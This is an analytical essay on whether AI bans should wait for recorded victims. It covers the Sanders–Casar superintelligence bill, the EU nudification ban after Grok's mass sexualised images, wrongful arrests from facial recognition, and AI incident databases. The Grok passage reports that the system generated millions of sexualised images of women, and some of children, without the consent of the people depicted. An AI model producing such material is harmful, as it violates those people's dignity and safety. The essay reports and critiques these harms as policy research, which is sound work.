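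Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption, which protects jobs, gives no protection against criminals, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Their case on safety rests on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to prepare. They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree, and consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it does any of the following:

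- It restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, especially where a less restrictive measure could deal with the risk.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Rights and reliability critics think precaution can be warranted, but that it needs a stronger justification because nobody has clear evidence that the harm will occur as predicted.

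These critics also doubt that restriction would work. Governments have had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons through treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep a capability out of circulation for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to models that companies run on their own servers, and eventually license each release. The critics ask advocates of restriction to say in advance which of these steps they would stop at.

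Two episodes from the 1990s support their fear of overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The encryption controls were a false positive because they restricted something that proved far more useful than harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor do not examine comparable cases in which an early restriction prevented a disaster, apart from the partial success with nuclear weapons.

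Their alternative is *resilience*, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict internet access. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and released fixes faster. Defenders also adopted automated tools that had long been better than any human at finding vulnerabilities, even though attackers could download the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Against biological attacks, they propose better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

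These critics admit that the earlier transitions were painful. Fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage. The critics also accept that restricting access to advanced AI may help briefly, and they consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

The three criteria do not sharply separate the Sanders–Casar bill from the EU's nudification ban, since each measure clearly meets one of them. The bill rests on anticipated harm. But it would have to go through Congress, so it does not bypass normal governance, and if a superintelligence escaped human control, the company that built it would be directly responsible. The nudification ban rests mostly on documented harm and went through the EU's ordinary legislative process, but it holds providers responsible for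 what their users do. The two measures differ in how much they restrict. A company can comply with the EU rule by adding safeguards, but it could comply with the bill only by giving up the project.

Resilience also suits some harms better than others. A hospital can repair its computers after an attack, but a woman cannot undo the harm once her colleagues have seen a fake sexual image of her. The proposal also does not address loss of control, which would leave nobody able to organise repairs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", which may be one reason for the omission.

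Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience also has a practical weakness. It requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local bodies to cooperate, and the US federal government has a poor record at this. Unilateral restrictions tempt politicians partly because they are easier to carry out. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restriction depends on a single barrier. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on that barrier would have no other defence ready.

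### Justice

Someone a company has wronged can demand compensation and an end to the practice, but someone it may wrong one day has no such claim yet. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell relied on something like this idea in March 2023, when they replied to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter had cited their paper on the risks of language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. It traced present harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted a say in the rules for the people most affected, including migrants under automated border surveillance and workers who filter disturbing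 material out of models.

Philosophers and economists discuss a related question as the problem of identified and statistical lives. Thomas Schelling posed it in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He wrote that strangers will flood the post office with small change if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation, but few will weep at the news that, without a sales tax, hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic confirmed this tendency in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), where people gave more than twice as much after reading about one named girl as after reading statistics about hunger. Teaching people about the bias reduced what they gave to the girl and did not increase what they gave to the people described by the statistics.

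The experiment shows how people react but doesn't settle whether they are right. Suppose a mine owner can either rescue one trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death from each of 1,000 other miners. Each choice saves one life on average. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends comparing people's claims one at a time and discounting each by the probability that the person will suffer the harm. On that view, the trapped miner has by far the strongest claim, because he faces certain death and each of the others faces only a 1-in-1,000 risk.

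The standard reply is that a statistical victim is a real person whose name nobody knows yet. If the safety work would save two lives on average, every miner would have preferred it if asked before the accident, because it improves each miner's chance of survival. Always favouring the named person would lead to more deaths over time.

This debate helps critics of AI less than it seems to, because the trapped miner can still be rescued, whereas the people in a record of AI harm have already suffered it. A ban on nudification mostly protects people whose images nobody has yet faked, and they are statistical victims too. Past victims can claim repair. The United Nations' 2005 principles on remedies for gross violations of human rights list "guarantees of non-repetition" among the forms of reparation, alongside compensation. By analogy, victims could reasonably ask for a ban as part of their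 reparation, especially if the company still sells the product.

Catastrophic risk still matters even if people's claims are discounted by the probability of harm. If superintelligence had a 5% chance of killing everyone, each living person would face a 5% chance of death, fifty times the risk to each of the 1,000 miners. These people are also identifiable, unlike unborn generations. The argument from justice therefore gives recorded victims a special claim to redress, but it does not show that governments may neglect a large risk to the living, though it is difficult to establish that the risk is 5%.

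### Attention

In their reply to the Future of Life Institute, Gebru and colleagues agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wanted regulators to look at exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

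One of the two claims in this complaint is that talk of catastrophe serves the companies. Bender made this claim two months later, when AI executives and scientists signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. In a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quotes, Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. The suspicion has lasted. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the industry. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also suspect that executives who now favour slowing down may have selfish reasons, but they warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

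Samrat X and Sharma are right to keep the two questions apart, because a self-interested person can still give an accurate warning. The charge is strongest against vague statements that commit a company to nothing, or against licensing rules that only large firms could afford to follow. It is much weaker against a permanent ban on the product the leading companies are trying to build.

The other claim is that attention to future catastrophe leaves less for present harm. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, gave this claim a general form in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology. He described a common sleight of hand in which a writer introduces a possibility with an "if", such as medicine one day abolishing ageing, and then treats it as settled. Anyone who questions the research becomes, in this argument, complicit in murder. In Nordmann's phrase,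 "an imagined future overwhelms the present". He argued that ethical concern is scarce, so directing it at improbable futures leaves less for developments already under way.

One of Nordmann's examples is Nick Bostrom's 2006 argument that any picture of the world in 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to take it seriously. He contrasted the AI case with global warming, where the public first satisfied itself that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and the forecast did not depend on any new scientific breakthrough.

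Nordmann's own test supports a different conclusion about AI in 2026. Under that test, an extrapolation is reasonable when the vision behind it underwrites research that people are already funding. Companies now openly spend money on building superintelligence, so their plans deserve attention now. Nordmann also recommended asking why anyone should accept a promised technological future, which is what supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill are asking. However, the test does not show that predictions of extinction are correct. In *Explorative nanophilosophy*, Grunwald accepts speculation in thinking about technology if people make clear what kind of knowledge it offers, but he denies that it is applied ethics. On that view, speculation could help people decide what to investigate, but a ban would need firmer support.

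Nordmann offered no measurements to show that speculation crowds out other concerns. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens among the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening paragraphs on a single topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the fourth group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in content.

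Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | February (3,000 in the US) | May (3,000 in the US and UK) | June (4,800 in the US) |
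|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If catastrophe stories distracted people, the figures in the last three rows would be negative, but only one is, the drop of 0.42 in May. That drop narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger June study did not reproduce it. In June, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction.

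That is good evidence against the simple claim that a few alarming headlines make the public care less about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to catastrophic-risk advocates, goes too far in treating the matter as closed. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas a legislative committee has limited hearing days and a regulator has a limited budget. The experiments also tested a single brief exposure, while companies lobby officials for years, and no experiment recruited its sample from lawmakers or their staff. To find out whether legislators neglect present harms, someone would have to compare hearings, bills and spending before and after warnings of catastrophe became common. The nudification ban shows that a legislature can act on present harm while those warnings continue,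 though it is only one case.

Extinction may not be an effective subject for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of advocacy groups, tested messages about AI and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. Similarly, in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-executive director Amba Kak wants people to see AI as an issue "affecting people’s material lives". Documented harm is therefore politically useful to all campaigners, including those who most fear catastrophe.

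### Which bans the critics support

Critics who share these arguments want different laws. In 2019, AI Now asked regulators to ban the use of affect recognition, software said to read emotions, in important decisions about people's lives. In 2021, the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch and other European organisations sought bans on practices such as predictive policing. Gebru and colleagues put transparency, accountability and the prevention of exploitative labour practices first, according to DAIR.

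Narayanan and Kapoor mostly don't want bans on either uses or capabilities. They support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and they see it as an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies. Anyone who starts from the argument from justice will see that as a defect, because the public would pay to defend itself against products that others sell at a profit.

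Some rights critics also take future dangers seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts long-term risks as a legitimate concern but objects to focusing solely on artificial general intelligence when existing models already need urgent governance. Gebru and Dylan Hadfield-Menell both signed a 2023 statement on harm and policy from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Hadfield-Menell also joined Casper and Krueger in criticising excessive demands for evidence.

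Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are unreliable, offers the clearest support for a limit on capabilities. Marcus (2026) opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September, the day its sponsors first announced it. He wrote that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also faulted the bill for underestimating how hard it is to measure AI capabilities and for focusing on hypothetical risks at the expense of current ones.

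But Marcus did not reject the whole bill. It would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) notes, and Marcus thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. The post recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as a model for a revised bill. Under that wording, work on narrow tools could continue, but developers could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to a capable independent authority that they can align, control and oversee them.

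This rule would restrict a capability without requiring that anyone has already been harmed. Like the Wingspread statement, it would place the burden of proof on the developer. Marcus prefers it to a ban that only Congress could lift, because it gives companies a standard to meet and therefore a reason to do the safety research.

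## Which records of harm have led to bans, and how good are they?

Critics who want bans to rest on recorded victims need records good enough to act on. Nudification tools and facial recognition both have substantial records of harm, and governments have banned some uses of each. The EU acted on nudification after a wave of abuse that journalists and researchers counted almost as it happened. But San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition before the public knew of any of the wrongful arrests that campaigners now cite.

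### The Grok images

Users of X can reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok's public account to alter it, and the altered picture appears publicly. In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. The requests multiplied on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

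Conger and colleagues at the New York Times estimated how many of the images were sexual, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online hate and disinformation. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) analysed a separate sample for the research organisation AI Forensics.

| Organisation | Images examined | Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 posted 1–7 January | Two AI models, with manual checks of a selection | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
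| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted classification | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million in eleven days |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | A Google AI model, with a manual check of 100 images | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%, with no estimated total |

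The two totals differ partly because the Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's arithmetic. The CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and applied that share to an estimated 4.6 million images:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The same calculation, applied to the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, gives an estimate of more than 23,000. That figure is less certain because it is based on so few images. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and the software may also have got people's ages wrong.

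Other estimates vary more widely. According to Indicator, the AI detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Even that rate would mean more than 1,400 images a day, but the Times total works out at about 139 a minute. Copyleaks examined only the images it could observe on the day the surge began, and called its figure conservative. At the high end, the researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot.

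None of these researchers counted victims. One woman may appear in many images, and software that classifies images cannot detect whether the person shown agreed. Musk presumably agreed to the images of himself, but Bouchaud's data suggest that many others had no say. In 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok, the person asking had not written the original post, though that figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so Bouchaud infers that most of the people depicted were regular users or minor influencers.

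The totals also leave out whatever users made in private. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and, the following week, barred users from asking Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that these restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website. Outsiders could count the public images only because Grok posted them openly, and their access was limited even on X. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on such images, which went well beyond Grok.

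### From the images to the ban

The EU could move quickly because a suitable bill was already under discussion. The European Commission's draft of the bill, a package to simplify the AI Act, dates from 19 November 2025, six weeks before the surge, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). In a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, McNamara said that Parliament had made a nudification ban a key part of its negotiating mandate. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

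The two institutions signed the law on 8 July, just over six months after the surge began. The ban did not apply until 2 December, about eleven months after the start of the surge.

Both figures make the EU's response look better than it was, because the harm began before Grok. Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, found that a single website, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Lawmakers therefore had evidence of the harm years before they banned the tools. The Grok images added scale and publicity, and they appeared on a platform that politicians use.

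The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) bans nudification without consent. Point (bb) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to do so, for example when police investigate a crime or a company tests its own safeguards.

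The ban applies to a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, in two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make the forbidden material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses the system, breaks the rule only by using it to make such material deliberately. According to the recitals, where lawmakers explain their reasons for the law, providers may still develop the technical ability to generate such images.

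Jarovsky explains that small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two maximum fines, €35 million or 7% of turnover. A small firm with annual turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000 for selling a nudification app. National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers, but the Commission takes that role for AI built into very large online platforms.

The ban does not match the harm that the researchers counted. Its recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that neither reveal intimate parts nor show sexually explicit activity, so an ordinary bikini picture of an adult falls outside the ban. The CCDH and AI Forensics included people in swimwear in their counts. None of the published totals separates those images from the ones the EU now forbids, so it is unknown what fraction of the three million images the ban would have stopped. The ban is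 narrower on this point than the rule X adopted in January for Grok's public account, which mentions bikinis. Women in such pictures may still have remedies under national privacy or image-rights law.

Lawmakers did not rely on the totals. Their recitals give no figures and do not name Grok. They cite the "widespread use" of such systems, call the material sexual violence, and describe a severe risk of lasting psychological harm. Justifying the ban without totals is reasonable, because the wrong done to one woman does not depend on how many others suffered it. The totals matter more for deciding how urgent the problem is and how much time regulators should spend on it.

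### The wrongful arrests

Police facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, every result is an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

A facial recognition search led to the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. Someone had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at Maryland banks in December 2019 and January 2020. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran the search and replied with Williams's name. Detectives thought the two women looked alike in photographs and obtained warrants without checking whether Williams had been in Maryland, where she had never set foot. She was arrested in June 2021, spent six months in jail and lost her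 job.

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe her as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested because police relied on a false match. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, dates their list to April 2026. By 10 June the count had reached 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

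The true number is almost certainly higher. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes how police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. The ACLU's June list of states with known cases does not include Kentucky, so his case would bring the total to at least 16.

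Counts by other organisations differ. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) found at least eleven incidents of this kind in one database in October 2025. Five months later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine. The number of victims cannot have fallen, so the two counts must be based on different sources or criteria. Anyone who cites a figure in support of a ban should say who compiled it and what they counted.

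### Bans before and after victims

Publicity about these arrests did not prompt the first ban on police use of facial recognition by a major American city. San Francisco voted for that ban in May 2019. The first of the arrests to attract wide attention, that of Robert Williams in Detroit, took place in January 2020 and reached the national press that June.

Supporters of the San Francisco ban relied on tests and on arguments about civil liberties. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women in up to 34.7% of cases, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The same year, the ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Neither test showed that anyone had been jailed, and the first did not test whether software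 could match faces to identities. The city's lawmakers also objected to constant government monitoring, an objection that would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

This ban therefore did not follow any victim whom anyone could have cited. Nijeer Parks was already a victim in one sense, since police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had arrested him in February 2019, three months before the vote, but his case was not yet public. San Francisco's lawmakers acted on anticipated harm, and later arrests elsewhere bore out their prediction that false matches would hurt people. A strict rule requiring documented harm would have forced the city to wait.

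Cities that acted after June 2020 could cite Williams. Yu and Wessler report that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions now ban police use of facial recognition. Detroit is not one of them, although three of the fourteen people on the ACLU's list were arrested there. Under a settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer request a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. The recorded cases in Detroit thus led to a narrower rule than the one San Francisco had adopted without any recorded victims. Lawmakers responding to a recorded failure focus on the step that went wrong, whereas those who object to surveillance itself object to every use.

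The ban imposed on Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is a better example of one that followed recorded harm. The company used facial recognition from October 2012 to July 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive, the software allegedly misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers disproportionately often. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, banned the company from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years as part of a settlement.

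The order was based on what had happened to shoppers, and it bound only the company responsible. It prevented a repetition and warned other shops. But it came eleven years after Rite Aid started using the software and more than three years after it stopped, too late to protect the people whom staff had wrongly suspected. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the FTC's allegations at trial.

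### How harm enters the record

Most public knowledge of AI harm starts with a journalist, a lawsuit or a complaint by a campaigning group. The AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020, groups such reports by incident. By October 2025 it had more than 1,200 incidents, including near misses. The OECD's monitor automatically collects and classifies incidents from news sources. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, held more than 1,500 incidents and issues when *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) used it to classify harms.

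These collections make scattered cases easy to find, but an incident is a poor unit for counting. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers seven named people whom police wrongly arrested, including Jason Vernau, who is not among the ACLU's fourteen. The entry also lists the Florence police among the departments involved but doesn't name Osorio. Appearing in several databases doesn't make an event better established either. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) takes its figure of at least eight arrests from the Washington Post, whose reporting the AI Incident Database also uses, so both would have repeated any mistake the newspaper made.

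Courts can obtain evidence that reporters cannot. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Many people lost hours although their health had not changed, and they complained. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software, which had miscalculated care for more than 19% of beneficiaries. But only people who can find a lawyer benefit from this scrutiny, and a lawsuit may take years to produce a finding. In Osorio's case, the judge has so far decided only that the claim may proceed.

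Hoffmann's study, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows what people can learn from such records despite their faults. CSET researchers had examined more than 200 incidents, tracing the chain of events from the use of an AI system to the injury. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from them, and then checked that the categories fitted a random sample of 200 incidents:

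- *Harm by design:* a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as a nudification app.
- *Misuse:* a user does harm with a system that its developer meant for something else.
- *Attacks on AI systems:* an attacker makes a system leak data, malfunction or ignore its safeguards.
- *AI failures:* a system makes errors or produces biased results.
- *Failures of human oversight:* the people supervising a system do not catch its mistakes.
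- *Integration harm:* a system works as intended but does damage in its setting, as when Amazon's search engine promoted books containing vaccine misinformation.

This classification helps explain which harms a ban can address. Hoffmann considers prohibition effective against harm by design when society finds the harm unacceptable. The EU's nudification ban uses a test of intended purpose to cover apps designed for nudification, and it addresses the misuse of other systems by requiring safeguards. A ban is a blunter response to a failure of oversight, because better supervision might prevent the harm while keeping the benefit.

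Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. Simple, single-purpose systems have done much of the damage. This finding supports rights and reliability critics who want lawmakers to look at how people use existing systems, and suggests that a limit on the most capable models would have prevented few of the recorded harms. But a database of past incidents cannot show what a much more capable system would do.

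### What the records leave out

Many victims never learn that an AI system was involved. In cases that the Washington Post investigated, police did not tell defendants that facial recognition had helped identify them, according to the AI Incident Database. Miami's police department acknowledged in 2023 that it might not have told prosecutors either, according to another entry in the database. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the bank's investigator told police in one county about the software but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. If only those two counties had been involved, her arrest might have looked like an ordinary witness mistake.

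Abercrombie and colleagues point out that, without reporting laws, developers and deployers gain little by admitting problems and may face legal or financial trouble if they do. Members of the public also often fail to report harm, partly because they know little about it. Opponents of a ban may then cite the small number of recorded harms as a reason to wait.

Hoffmann warns that because the AI Incident Database depends on journalism, it contains too many striking or fashionable cases and probably too few of the duller integration harms. A rising number of entries may therefore reflect more harm, more AI use or more reporters covering the subject. A legislature that banned whatever appeared most often in a database would be basing its decision partly on what editors chose to cover. Some harms also never take the form of an incident, such as the effect on education when students rely too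 heavily on AI.

Even when nobody doubts that a person suffered harm, people disagree about the cause. The Federation of American Scientists calls facial recognition errors "as much human as machine", and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* blames police bias and bad protocol. Two other arrests give this view some support, because officers could have seen that they had the wrong person. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was visibly not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted.

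Yu and Wessler reply that a human check adds little, because the software misleads the people who are supposed to check it. It picks out an innocent person who resembles the suspect. Police then show a witness that person's photograph alongside photographs of people who look less like the suspect, so the witness chooses the lookalike. At least seven of the wrongful arrests followed such a line-up.

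Both accounts can be true, and the choice between them matters more for deciding on a remedy than for establishing that harm occurred. If careless officers are the main cause, a rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest might be enough, but many departments already had such a rule. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy was to treat a match only as a lead, and the detective relied on it anyway. Repeated breaches are a good argument for something stronger than internal policy. Whether that has to be a ban depends partly on how well binding rules like those in Detroit and Indiana work.

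The most serious gap is the missing total. A list of known wrongful arrests does not reveal how often facial recognition leads to one. To work out a rate, researchers would need to know how many searches police run and how many wrongful arrests never become public. According to the OECD entry, limited disclosure requirements leave the full extent of such incidents unknown. Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that researchers know of ten wrongful arrests:

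| Hypothetical number of searches | Rate if the ten known cases are all there are | Rate if only one case in ten is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The ten wrongful arrests could mean a rate of one in every ten searches or one in every 100,000, depending on how many searches police ran. Hardly anyone would defend the technology at the higher rate, but at the lower rate a police chief could argue that it solves many crimes for each mistake. To support that argument, the chief would also need a record of successful searches.

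A rights critic may answer that six months in jail for a crime somebody else committed is intolerable, however rarely it happens. That is a strong reason to compensate Kimberlee Williams and change how police obtain warrants, but a weaker one for a complete ban, because witnesses also identify the wrong people and a city that gives up the software will rely on them more. To show that a ban would reduce the number of innocent people in jail, its supporters would need to compare wrongful arrests with and without facial recognition. Those who object to the surveillance itself would not need that comparison.

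## Do rights-based bans always wait for victims?

Like San Francisco, the EU has banned uses of AI before it could name a victim. It did so with several of the eight practices originally prohibited by the AI Act's Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025.

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained four of the eight bans: harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and police use of live biometric identification in public. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), lawmakers later added the other four, and rights groups played an important role. These ban predicting from a person's profile whether they will commit a crime, indiscriminately collecting facial images to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work and in education, and using biometric data to sort people by traits such as race or religion.

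### The evidence for three of the bans

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) says that robust evidence of harm from AI was "scarce" because nobody was monitoring it systematically. It says this when explaining how the Commission chose which systems to regulate as high-risk, but its case for the bans also contains little such evidence.

*Social scoring* means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them worse, either in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what they did. In one example from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a municipality withdraws benefits from residents its software rates as untrustworthy, partly because they returned library books late.

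The 2021 argument against scoring rested mainly on principle. Officials wrote that rating citizens on a mass scale would be contrary to democracy, freedom and equality before the law. In a footnote they cited China's social credit plan, a system in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, and SyRI, a Dutch tool for detecting welfare fraud. A Dutch court had found that SyRI interfered unduly with the private lives of everyone it affected.

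The 2025 guidelines cite more tangible injuries. They refer to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, including an ombudsman's report on 232 families whom the tax authority had treated with disproportionate harshness, and to a Polish system for scoring unemployed people, which Poland abandoned as unconstitutional. All these European cases concern public bodies profiling particular groups, such as benefit claimants. The only real example of a general score covering all citizens is Chinese.

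*Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* describes relatively little debate between Parliament and the Council on banning social scoring, which suggests that lawmakers needed little persuading. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes, they justified the ban in recital 31 by saying that scoring "may lead to" discrimination and exclusion, and by citing its effect on dignity and privacy. Regulators don't need a victim to enforce the ban either, because under the guidelines a system can break the rule before it has hurt anyone if it is capable of producing the forbidden treatment. That treatment can be as mild as an extra fraud inspection.

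The documents cite no worker or pupil injured by emotion recognition. The 2021 assessment mentions "serious doubts" about the science and a lie-detection project tested at the Greek, Hungarian and Latvian borders, but the Commission did not propose a ban. Lawmakers later added one, explaining in recital 44 that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, that the systems are unreliable and intrusive, and that employers and schools hold power over those they monitor. The guidelines cite a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who found that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, so software that treats a scowl as anger will miss most angry people.

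However, unreliability cannot be the whole reason for the ban, because it would not explain the ban's exceptions. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may use the same software on its customers. The software is no more accurate on customers, but they can hang up, while an employee may lose a job. Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank in 2022 for analysing emotions in recorded calls, but that case was mainly about customers, whom the ban does not protect.

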